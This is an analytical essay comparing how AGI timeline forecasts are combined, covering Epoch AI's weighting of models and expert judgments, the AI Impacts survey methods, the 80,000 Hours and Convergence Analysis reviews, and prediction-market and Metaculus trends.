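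The two rules differ most when one forecaster is very confident. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives an example with two forecasters, one at 10% and the other at 1%. The linear average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the linear average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to 1.0%. Whether the larger drop is an improvement depends on whether the second forecaster knows something or is just overconfident.

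*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear average, using the case of two experts who say 10% and 1% and a listener who has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, the linear average is correct, by the same argument that Epoch AI used for its models. So the dispute is about whether the forecasts are competing answers or partial views of the evidence. Splitting the sources into models and judgments is a sensible way to handle this, but the two overlap. Cotra's model, for example, contains a good deal of personal judgment because she set the weights on its six anchors herself.

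### The combined forecasts

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear average | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgments, geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The combined curve doesn't reach 90% until 3022 because of how the models are weighted. The two inside-view models hold 0.53 of the weight, so even after both reach 100%, the outside-view models must average about 79% before the combined curve reaches 90%, which takes centuries. The combined median of 2089 is fragile for a similar reason. It comes from averaging one model that reaches 78% by 2100 with others that are mostly around 20%, and no single model has a median near it.

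Vasco Grilo, another forum commenter, noticed that the two medians are 44 years apart and asked how much weight each group should get. Epoch AI had published the curves separately. A linear average with equal weights gives a probability of 42% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, which puts the median in the 2060s. This would be odd, though, because the judgments already take account of the models, so the average counts the models twice.

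### Checking the 2050 figures by hand

Anyone can try to reproduce the combined figures from the published table. For the models, multiply each 2050 probability by its average weight and add up the results:

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% ≈ 29%

For the judgments, first convert to odds. In 2050 these are 0.67 for the AI Impacts survey, 1.70 for Metaculus, 1.5 for both Samotsvety and Cotra, and 0.79 for Karnofsky. Then

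0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.5^0.40 × 1.5^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 ≈ 1.34

and 1.34/2.34 is about 57%, the published figure. The models' 29% is two points above the published 27%.

Rounding doesn't explain the gap. Each printed probability is within half a point of the true one, so their average is too, and rounding the weights adds only a few tenths of a point. Two of the printed weights also don't quite match the individual scores. The eight scores for biological anchors average 0.52, but the printed average is 0.50, and the scores for phase transitions average 0.14, but the printed average is 0.16. Correcting both makes the gap slightly larger, because it gives more weight to the model with the highest probability.

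The fitted curves are a better candidate. A gamma curve fitted by least squares to the three printed probabilities for biological anchors, counting from 2022, passes through roughly 13% in 2030, 43% in 2050 and 81% in 2100. The model's own figures are 8%, 47% and 78%. Here is what happens to the combined forecast if that one curve replaces the printed row:

| Models combined | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
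|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, from the printed table | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| By hand, with a gamma curve for biological anchors | 9% | 27% | 53% |
| Published | 8% | 27% | 54% |

The match is within a point in all three years, though it isn't perfect because the other four sources also have fitted curves. The published average therefore most likely combines smoothed versions of the forecasts, which differ by several points from the rows printed above that average.

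### How much do the weights and the rule matter?

A two-point gap is small compared with the disagreement among the staff. Respondent 5 gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14, and respondent 3 gave 0.83. The same calculation puts the models at about 16% by 2050 with respondent 5's weights and about 41% with respondent 3's. The other six respondents' weights give results between 25% and 38%.

The gap is even wider by 2100, when respondent 5's combined probability is 33% and respondent 3's is 69%. Respondent 5's combined median would come after 2100, and respondent 3's in about the 2060s. Both work at the same organisation and looked at the same five models, so the models' combined median of 2089 reflects the average opinion of eight colleagues.

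The combined judgment-based forecast depends much less on whose weights are used, with the 2050 probability ranging only from 54% to 59%. People's weights also varied a lot here, from 0.05 to 0.47 for Cotra's personal forecast, but this changes the result little because all five forecasts lie between 40% and 63%.

The averaging rule can be varied in the same way. A third option is the weighted median, found by sorting the probabilities from lowest to highest and taking the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half.

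| Rule | Models by 2050 | Judgments by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 29% | 57% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% |
| Weighted median | 47% | 60% |

The 47% depends on the corrected weight of 0.52 for biological anchors. Because that is more than half the total weight, the weighted median is the same as Cotra's model, and the combined median date moves from 2089 to 2052. A median makes little sense for five sources when one has this much weight. With the printed weight of exactly 0.50, the result could be anywhere from 25% to 47%.

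Epoch AI wrote that the models' combined forecast is sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". That looks wrong for 2050 if the choice is between the two rules it used. Switching rules moves the result by 5 percentage points, while switching from one staff member's weights to another's moves it by 25. For 2100, both rules give 51%.

The remark makes more sense for the distant future. If one model with half the weight has reached 99.9% by some year while the others are still at 30%, a linear average gives 65%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 95%, because the first model's odds of 999 to 1 far outweigh the others' odds. With the geometric mean, the combined curve would reach 90% centuries before 3022.

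### The survey figure had already been through the same steps

Nine of Epoch AI's ten sources gave the forecast of a model, a person or a relatively small group. For the tenth, the AI Impacts survey, the survey team had already fitted curves to hundreds of people's answers and averaged them. A compiler who copies the resulting date, 2059, also adopts every choice behind it. On behalf of AI Impacts, Adamczewski used the raw answers from the 2023 round to test how much those choices matter.

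The wording of the question had the biggest effect. The survey asked some people about HLMI, which covers every task, and others about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on the survey, gives a 50% date of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates ought to be about the same.

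Part of the 69-year gap may come from how the team asked the questions. It asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they answered the questions about tasks, but not the ones about occupations. It also asked about the automation of several specific jobs before asking about all occupations. Even so, the respondents probably didn't have a settled view of the matter.

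Answers also depended on whether people were asked for years or probabilities. When asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, people gave a median answer of 20 years away. Those asked for the probability by a fixed date gave a median of 30% within 20 years, reaching 50% only at 40 years. The survey team pools both groups' answers, so its headline date falls between the two.

The team then has to combine the individual curves, and Adamczewski found that several obvious methods fail on this data. Averaging the years people gave fails because some gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. The geometric mean of odds fails because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. At 0% the odds are zero, and one zero makes the whole product zero.

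Capping extreme answers, for example by counting everything below 1% as 1%, avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on where the caps are. Adamczewski calculated that the linear average is about the same as a geometric mean with caps at 10% and 90%. He thought those caps were far too strict, because the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

This leaves the linear average, which the survey team has always used, and the median. The median has the advantage of giving the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. It starts lower than the average and ends higher, so it describes a more confident group. Adamczewski chose the median but rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". He also put the task and occupation answers together with equal weight, and replaced the gamma curves with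 more flexible ones that go through all three of a respondent's points. The results are quite different from the familiar ones:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, linear average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, linear average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

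(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Replacing the gamma curves made almost no difference to the total, even though some of the individual fits were terrible. Least squares tends to match two of a respondent's points and miss the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. Adamczewski's explanation was that squared gaps are the wrong measure, because by that measure the step from 90% to 99.98% is smaller than a step from 50% to 61%. These errors hardly affect an average over a great many respondents. Epoch AI used the same kind of curve for groups of only five sources, with half the weight on one of them, so a bad fit has nothing to cancel it. The apparent four-point error in the biological anchors curve is enough alone to shift the combined figure.

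Compilers also overlook how much respondents disagree. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Earlier reports on the survey showed a 95% confidence band around the average curve, which is narrow because thousands of people answered. The band measures how precisely the team knows the average, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski recommended quoting two points on the curve instead of a single median, for example that researchers think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

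Other surveys have combined their answers in different ways, so comparing their medians is risky. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, used a "median parameters" method to draw its curves. Presumably this means taking the middle value of each parameter across the respondents' fitted curves.

People who quote the 2023 survey nearly always choose the earlier of its two dates, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the paper and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the task date, and one gave both. Epoch AI made the same choice with the 2022 round, listing the task median of 2059. The median for occupations in that round was 2164, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

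The choice had little effect on the combined curve because the survey's weight is only 0.08. If the occupations question had supplied a probability of, say, 10% by 2050 instead of the 40% in the table, the combined judgment for 2050 would have been 54% instead of 57%.

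## How do reviews in prose reach a verdict without computing an average?

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd compared five groups of forecasters for 80,000 Hours in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025), now published as *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Epoch AI asked eight people to rate numerically how much they trusted each source, but Todd did not collect such ratings. He also left out quantitative models, which made up half of Epoch AI's table.

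For each group, Todd's summary table gives the year by which it sees a 25% chance of AGI. In shortened form:

| Group | 25% date | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | Best view of the next systems; most accurate about recent progress | Selection bias; incentives to hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection bias | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
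| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Probably selected for that interest; skill may not carry over to AGI |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the 2023 boom; skill may not carry over |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | about 2029 | Excellent track record; know more about AI | Skill may not carry over; even more selected for thinking AI matters |

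The date for company leaders took the most interpretation. Their forecast of two to five years, counted from January 2025, runs from early 2027 to early 2030. Todd doesn't explain how he turned this into a 25% chance by 2026, but he may have treated the near end of the range as the 25% point. Other statements by the same people are harder to convert. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of "thousands of days", which could mean anything from 5 to 25 years. (He was talking about superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, so he may expect AGI sooner.)

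Todd distrusts the researchers' numbers because some of their forecasts have already failed. In 2022 they expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they changed the date to 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023 and could definitely do it by 2024.

The researchers' answers also conflict. Together they gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better than humans by about 2032, but the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. An AI that can do every task can do that job too. Some of the conflict may arise because the 25% comes from an average curve, which a minority with high probabilities can pull up, while the 5% is a median.

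Todd also cites the survey's later dates for automating all occupations, with a 20% chance by 2079. This figure looks wrong, or at least comes from a different calculation, because Adamczewski's rerun of the survey's original method reached 20% in 2051. Todd suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping some jobs, such as the priesthood, even when AI could do them better, and that they may not have thought carefully about the question.

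The 33 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest. Todd writes that they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, but his table lists 2047. For Samotsvety, he infers a 25% chance by about 2029 from a 28% chance by 2030, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's table. His table lists the Metaculus definition of AGI for Samotsvety, but the group had used an adversarial Turing test.

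### A verdict that hardly depends on the weights

Todd concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, even if many experts disagree. He also concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, so together they can neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. He says he puts "some weight on all the groups", which "averages" out to the view that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility. He never states the weights, so this is not an arithmetic average.

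Todd can reach a verdict without an average because nearly any reasonable weights lead to the same answer. Suppose a "realistic possibility" means at least a 10% chance before the end of 2030. (In a companion article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd calls anything below 10% clearly overconfident.) Interpolating between published points gives about 44% for the Metaculus forecasters and just under 20% for the researchers. Samotsvety gave 28%. Only the superforecasters were below 10%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on one question in the tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

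If the superforecasters' forecast counts as 1% and the other three groups share the remaining weight equally, the superforecasters need about 70% of the total weight to bring the average below 10%. If the average includes only the researchers and the superforecasters, the superforecasters still need about half. This calculation leaves out the company leaders, which makes it more cautious.

The drawback is that the verdict is too vague for anyone to score afterwards, since it is compatible with both a 10% and a 40% chance by 2030. Todd's own forecast is more specific, but it doesn't come from the review. He prefers to reason from the causes of AI progress, and in the companion article he gives roughly 50:50 odds of AI with transformative effects by around 2030, though he says his estimate can vary from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

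Todd also argues that disagreement among experts doesn't justify inaction. If 30% of experts say a plane will explode and 70% say it won't, the sensible response is to treat an explosion as a serious risk. This is a good argument for preparing, but it does little to show when AGI will arrive. Most people would also refuse to board if only 5% of experts predicted an explosion, so the argument works for nearly any probability that isn't negligible.

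His claim that every group shortened its estimates goes slightly beyond his evidence. The review describes earlier and later views for four of the groups but gives only one forecast for the 2022 superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether their estimates changed. The claim is also out of date. When 80,000 Hours updated the Metaculus paragraph in February 2026, it noted that the forecast dates had moved two years later over the previous year, but it kept the summary sentence and left the January 2025 figures in the table.

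### Why 25% and not 50%?

Epoch AI led its summary with median dates. Todd instead uses the dates by which AGI has a 25% chance of having arrived, and he doesn't say why. Those dates suit his question, which is whether AGI might arrive soon enough to matter for people's plans now. Someone who thinks AGI would be dangerous wants to know when the chance of its arrival becomes serious, which happens well before that chance reaches 50%.

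The choice makes a large difference to how the forecasts look. Most of the same groups also have a published 50% date:

| Group | 25% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | none |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2027 | 2031 |
| Samotsvety | about 2029 | about 2041 |
| Published AI researchers | about 2032 | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | 2060 |

Three of the five 25% dates fall before 2030, but none of the 50% dates do. A reader of the middle column would think AGI might be only a few years away, while a reader of the right-hand column would probably expect it in the 2040s.

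The 25% dates also understate how much the groups disagree about when AGI will arrive if it doesn't come quickly. Metaculus's and Samotsvety's 25% dates are two years apart, but their 50% dates are ten years apart. The Metaculus forecasters' probability rises from 25% to 50% within four years, while the researchers' takes 15 years.

The headline dates in the two best-known compilations, Epoch AI's 2023 review and Todd's 2025 review, are about 15 years apart, mostly because they come from different points on the probability curve. Epoch AI's combined judgment-based forecast has a median of 2045, far later than any date in Todd's table except the superforecasters'. But the same forecast gives a 25% chance by 2030, only a year after the middle date in Todd's table.

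Readers can also easily mistake a 25% date for a prediction that AGI will arrive by then. A well-calibrated forecaster's 25% dates should pass without the predicted event three times out of four. The company leaders' 25% date is the end of 2026, so if it passes without AGI, that alone is weak evidence against them.

### What would an average of the dates mean?

Todd doesn't average his five dates, but readers can easily do so from his table. The mean is 2032.2 and the median is 2029. Removing just one of the five groups, the 2022 superforecasters, lowers the mean by nearly four years, to 2028.5, but lowers the median by only one year, to 2028. If the table used the February 2026 Metaculus reading, with a 25% date of 2029, the mean of all five would be 2032.6 and the median would still be 2029.

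The median has a simple meaning. Two groups reach 25% before 2029 and two reach it later. The mean is harder to interpret, and it is not the year in which the groups' average probability reaches 25%. The figures for the four groups with known 50% dates are enough to show this. By the end of 2031, the Metaculus forecasters are at 50%, Samotsvety is at about 30% and the researchers are at about 20%. Even if the superforecasters count as zero, the average is

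(50% + 30% + 20% + 0%) / 4 = 25%

The average probability reaches 25% by about 2031, but the mean of the same four groups' 25% dates is 2033.75, nearly three years later. The Metaculus forecasters give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Their 50% raises the average probability for 2031, but the mean of dates uses only their 2027 date.

Averaging dates also works poorly when a forecast is very late. Davidson's outside-view model gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, so it has no 25% date this century. A compiler would have to either leave the model out or use a later date that could push the mean far into the future. Averaging the probabilities of AGI by 2100 avoids this problem because the 20% can be included directly.

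A simple mean still involves a choice of weights. It gives each of the five groups one fifth, so the public remarks of a few executives count as much as a survey of 2,778 researchers. Nobody has argued for those weights. The groups also forecast somewhat different events at different times, so a date such as 2032.2 looks more precise than it is. The mean is useful mainly for seeing how much one group affects the result.

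### Should company leaders count at all?

*The case for AGI by 2030* opens with the dates given by company leaders. Readers objected that these leaders have strong reasons to name early dates, because they are competing for investment and hype is part of their job. One commenter said nobody relies on tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco or on Elon Musk about the future of Tesla. Another said Musk had promised full self-driving within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. This commenter suspected that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was doing something similar, because he had said two to three years in 2023 and was still saying it about 20 months later.

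The case against Amodei is weaker than it looks. Another commenter quoted both of his statements and showed that in 2023 he was talking about an AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, while in 2025 he was describing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a much higher bar. Todd's review still describes the leaders as a group as too optimistic in the past.

Todd replied that he wouldn't entirely defer to or ignore the leaders, and that his argument didn't rest on them. He distinguished asking an industry about the harm it causes from asking what its products will soon be able to do. For example, he thought it sensible to ask carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. A commenter answered that carmakers also gain from exaggerating, such as when they want subsidies.

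Another reader compared the forecasts with the companies' own revenue projections. OpenAI expected about $100–120 billion in 2029 and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027, against about $250 billion a year for Microsoft. These sums seem small for companies that expect to build AGI by then. Todd thought the nearer-term figures were compatible with early AGI, because revenue lags behind capability and a company might first use its best AI for its own research. He found OpenAI's 2029 figure harder to explain, and suggested the company might think investors wouldn't believe a higher one. A commenter asked whether this meant OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it implied otherwise.

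That question exposes a weakness in Todd's reply. A statement from someone with an incentive to exaggerate can still be useful evidence, but not if they would have said the same thing regardless of the facts. The best evidence that the leaders were responding to the facts is that their dates changed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five years away" in January 2025, shortly after new models trained to reason had produced much better results. A constant incentive can't explain a sudden change, but the incentive may have grown too, since the race for investment was getting more intense.

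Excluding the leaders' forecasts changes the overall picture less than the prominence of the dispute suggests. The mean 25% date moves from 2032.2 to 2033.75, and the median moves from 2029 to about 2030 or 2031. The leaders' forecasts have also held up better than the critics expected. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the following 18 months, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

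### Was Todd too quick to discount the superforecasters?

The opposite complaint was that Todd gave too little weight to people who expect AGI late. A commenter cited the researchers' 50% date of 2116 for automating all jobs, and a median superforecaster who put AGI at 2081. (The second figure probably comes from a different question in the XPT, since the tournament's question about "advanced AI" produced a 50% date of 2060.)

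Todd agreed that the superforecasters' view deserves consideration but called it "pretty weak evidence". The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT and the reasoning models that followed, and they badly misjudged how much computing power AI developers would use. They also didn't seem to know much about AI, and their skill at short-range questions may not transfer to forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

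These reasons aren't equally good. The doubt about short-range skill applies just as much to Metaculus and Samotsvety, whose dates are early, so it can't justify trusting the superforecasters less than them. The superforecasters' ignorance of AI is hard to weigh, because the people who know most about AI tend to be those who already thought it important. In one row of his table, Todd counts the Metaculus forecasters' interest in AI as a strength and their selection for that interest as a weakness. Of his three groups of forecasters, the one least interested in AI gives the latest date. Knowing more about AI may lead people to expect AGI sooner, or people who expect it sooner may be more likely to learn about AI, and the review provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

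The age of the forecasts is a better reason. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers' 50% date moved 13 years earlier between their 2022 and 2023 surveys. If the superforecasters' 25% date had moved as far, it would now be 2034, and the mean of Todd's table would fall to 2029.6. The adjustment is crude, and probably too large because 25% dates tend to move less than medians, but it shows that a compiler should update an old forecast rather than dismiss the people who made it. The Forecasting Research Institute put new questions about AGI to superforecasters in 2026, so a compiler no longer has to guess how their views have changed.

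One critic's broader charge was that Todd played down expert opinion when it went against his thesis and played it up when it agreed. His review does criticise every group, including those with early dates. But he gives the researchers little weight mainly because studying AI and forecasting it are different skills. That objection also applies to company leaders, yet he opened the companion article with their dates. Published weights would have settled whether he applied his standards evenly, but without them the text can support either view.

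### Making room for sceptics who give no date

An advantage of prose over calculation is that it can include people who refuse to give a number. *Timelines to Transformative AI* (Qureshi, 2024) makes more use of this advantage than Todd did. Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote the review for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI risk scenarios, and published it on 26 March 2024. It covers predictions of when AI capable of transforming society will first exist in a laboratory, which could be some time before that AI changes anything outside.

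The review covers surveys of researchers and the public, Metaculus, the XPT, 13 named individuals and two quantitative models, Cotra's and Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The Direct Approach estimates how much training computation an AI would need to write scientific papers that a judge couldn't tell from human ones. The reasoning is that if no judge can tell them apart, the AI can do the work as well as the human. The model bases its estimate on measured relationships between training computation and the quality of AI-generated text, then projects when developers will be able to afford that much computation. The resulting forecast is a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033.

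Qureshi chose the individuals by listing well-known people in the field, searching for their recent predictions and then looking for gaps. The first sample leaned heavily towards early dates, so Qureshi sought out sceptics. One was Robin Hanson, who thinks human-level AI is at least a century away. A commenter found it odd to see him in the table alongside leading AI researchers. Qureshi replied that a place in the table didn't mean equal weight, and that Hanson was useful because, unlike most sceptics, he had given rough numbers.

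The other two sceptics in the table are Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Neither had offered a date, so their entries read "Distant (unspecified)". An average would have to leave them both out. It would then lean towards early arrival, because sceptics are less likely to give dates. The review can instead report why they disagree. Mitchell argues that people mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence, and assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for machines. She also thinks that words such as "learning" make AI systems sound more human than they are, and she doubts that intelligence can be separated from having a body.

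Including the sceptics did little to change the conclusion. Qureshi found that most recent median dates lay 10 to 40 years ahead, or between 2034 and 2064, and treated Hanson as an exception. Two of the newer forecasts, Metaculus (2031) and the Direct Approach (2033), were earlier than that range. An automatically generated summary beneath the post restated the finding as a "10-50% chance" of transformative AI within 10 to 40 years. This is a weaker claim, because a median date of 2050 means a 50% chance by 2050, whereas the summary's wording is consistent with a chance of only 10%. Part of the confusion may come from a separate passage, which says that many AI safety experts see a 10–50% chance within 15 years.

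Qureshi was more careful than Todd about the trend towards earlier dates. The review finds that forecasts have clearly moved earlier since 2022, but it finds no clean pattern over a longer period. A survey of experts in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% date of 2040, seven years earlier than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023. More than a third of the median dates in the review were 20 to 40 years away when the forecasters gave them, which is roughly where forecasters have been placing AGI for decades. Qureshi took this as a reason for caution about any particular date, but still concluded that early arrival was plausible enough to prepare for, since governments and researchers would have little time if AGI came soon. Like Todd's plane, this is a judgment about how harmful it would be to be wrong, and it would hold even if the probabilities changed a lot.

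Hastings-Woodhouse gives expert opinion a smaller role in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. She sets out five arguments for early AGI and four for late AGI, and expert opinion appears only as the fifth argument for early AGI. There she considers how forecasts have changed rather than the dates themselves, and observes that people who have shortened their forecasts are much easier to find than people who have lengthened them.

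A change in the forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because it shows that AI progress surprised the forecasters but not that the next surprise will be in the same direction. Forecasters who expect to shorten their estimates next year should shorten them now. Her article came out in October 2025, and according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasts were already getting longer again in the second half of that year.

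## What do live dashboards and trackers show?

Dashboards stay current by pulling figures from forecasting platforms, whereas published reviews go out of date. Epoch AI's 2023 review, for example, still shows a Metaculus median of 2039, although the median had moved to 2031 by December 2024. Trackers also stay current, but people update them by hand, adding an entry when a forecaster publishes a new date.

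### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from Goodheart Labs, combines five questions from three sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column on prediction markets, credits the dashboard to Nathan Young. Three of the questions come from Metaculus: when the first general AI will appear, when a "weakly general" AI will appear, judged by an easier set of tests, and when an AI will pass a long adversarial Turing test. The fourth is a play-money market on Manifold, and the fifth is a real-money market on Kalshi about whether an AI will pass a Turing test before 2030.

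The dashboard turns these into one headline date. On 23 May 2026 that date was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a web page that lists AGI forecasts. If the interval leaves equal chances on either side, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2043.

The Kalshi market's price is a single probability, but the answers to the other four questions are dates, so it isn't obvious how to combine them. Neither Astral Codex Ten nor *Timeline* documents the dashboard's formula.

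A single probability fixes one point on an arrival curve, so anyone who wants a median from it must assume a shape for the rest. Suppose the Kalshi price is 20% at the start of 2026, four years before the deadline. Here are three gamma curves, the kind Epoch AI used, that all pass through 20% at the end of 2029:

| Annual chance, if it hasn't happened yet | Shape k | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Rises over time | 2 | 2034 |
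| Stays the same | 1 | 2038 |
| Falls over time | 0.5 | 2054 |

The same price is compatible with medians twenty years apart. At a price of 40%, the three medians all fall between late 2030 and late 2032, because the cumulative probability is already close to 50% when the market closes. A compiler could avoid choosing a curve shape by averaging the five sources' probabilities for the end of 2029 only, but that would produce a percentage for one year instead of the date the dashboard uses as its headline.

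The headline also depends on how many easy questions go into it. In December 2025 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 2027, according to *Timeline*. A trader in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* recorded the median for general AI as May 2033 on 24 December. The midpoint of the two is the summer of 2030, which isn't the median for either milestone. Adding another easy question would bring the headline forward even if no forecaster had changed their mind. When an AI passes the easier tests, the question on weakly general AI will close. If the dashboard then drops that question, AI progress will have moved the headline later.

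The easy questions probably also make the interval look narrower than it should for general AI. The Metaculus page for the question on weakly general AI (Anthony, 2020) also shows the forecast for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In late October 2025, the middle half of that forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045, leaving a 25% chance of a later date. Seven months later, the dashboard's interval left only about a 10% chance of a date after 2043. Forecasts for general AI moved somewhat earlier during those months, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

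### From market prices to an arrival curve

The Manifold market on the dashboard is called "AGI When?". Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* describes it as resolving to the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. In a market with yearly brackets, the price of each bracket serves as the probability that the event happens in that year. Adding the prices in order gives the arrival curve. With invented prices:

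| Bracket | Price | Probability of arrival by the end of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 12% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031 or later | 40% | 100% |

The curve rises from 48% to 60% during 2030, so if the chance is spread evenly over the year, the median falls about two months in. When brackets trade separately, their prices sometimes add up to more than 100%, and the compiler then divides each price by the total before building the curve.

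The last bracket holds 40% of the probability and doesn't show when in the following decades the event would happen, so a compiler can't use this market to find the date by which the event is 90% likely. To give an interval that ends in a year like 2043, the compiler has to take the later part of the curve from an assumption or another source.

Manifold also has a separate market for each deadline. In April 2025, *Will we get AGI before 2028?* stood at 25%, while the matching markets gave 4% for AGI before 2026 and 15% for AGI before 2027. These prices are already points on an arrival curve, and subtraction gives a 4% chance of arrival in 2025, 11% in 2026 and 10% in 2027. Because the markets are separate, the price for a later deadline could fall below the price for an earlier one until a trader noticed and profited from the mistake.

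In February 2025, traders in this series of markets gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028. By April this had fallen to 25%, and a copy of the Manifold page from May 2026 shows 15%.

Most of the fall from 25% to 15% can be explained by time passing without AGI. In April 2025, the 25 points included 4 for AGI arriving in 2025 and 11 for 2026, of which about 4 were for the months up to mid-May. Removing those 8 points leaves 17 out of 92, or about 18%. A rule change could explain some of the rest. In November 2025, a moderator tied these markets to another Manifold market on the year of AGI, so a "no" there settles these markets too.

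The fall from 47% to 25% is harder to explain, because it took only two months and no deadline passed. The most likely reason is that the market was small. Just over 200 people had traded in it by April, all with play money, so a few confident traders could move the price a long way.

Manifold's forecast for AGI went from earlier than Metaculus's to later during 2025. In February, Manifold's traders gave a 57% chance of AGI before 2029, which puts their median in 2028, about two years earlier than Metaculus's. Late in the year, The Information reported that Manifold traders gave even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036, while Metaculus's forecast was 2033. (The two Manifold figures may come from different markets.) An average of the two sites would have moved less than Manifold's prices did, so a dashboard's smooth line can hide large swings in its sources.

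In some of the busiest markets, traders bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has built AGI. In February 2025, Polymarket traders gave this a 27% chance within the year and Kalshi traders 24%. Manifold traders gave only a 14% chance that AGI would exist by then, whoever built it. A company might announce AGI early to attract attention, so these markets are partly forecasts of marketing decisions. According to The Information, the chance of an announcement in 2026 was 11% to 15%.

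Prediction markets that use real money also have limits as a guide to when AGI will arrive. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume is sports betting. He says large markets don't cover some important questions well, including whether scaling will lead all the way to AGI, because these questions take years to settle or are hard to settle at all. A Kalshi employee decides whether an event meets a market's written rules. Kalshi once settled a market on the size of the Oscars audience using a preliminary figure that the *New York Times* corrected the next day. The price for "an AI passes the Turing test before 2030" therefore partly reflects traders' guesses about how Kalshi will interpret its rules.

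### The Metaculus forecast since 2020

The Metaculus forecast for general AI is the longest live series. In 2020 the median was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder later reported that it had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The shift apparently happened between 2022 and 2023, since Epoch AI's figure from October 2022, 2039, falls between those two dates. The newest figures come from copies of Metaculus pages, made five days apart in March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and a second Longterm Wiki entry.

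| When | Median date for general AI | Roughly how far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years |
| About 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 years |
| October 2022 | 2039 | 17 years |
| About 2023 | October 2031 | 8 or 9 years |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 or 7 years |
| February 2025 | mid-2030 | 5½ years |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7½ years |
| 24 December 2025 | May 2033 | 7½ years |
| February 2026 | November 2033 | 8 years |
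| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ years |
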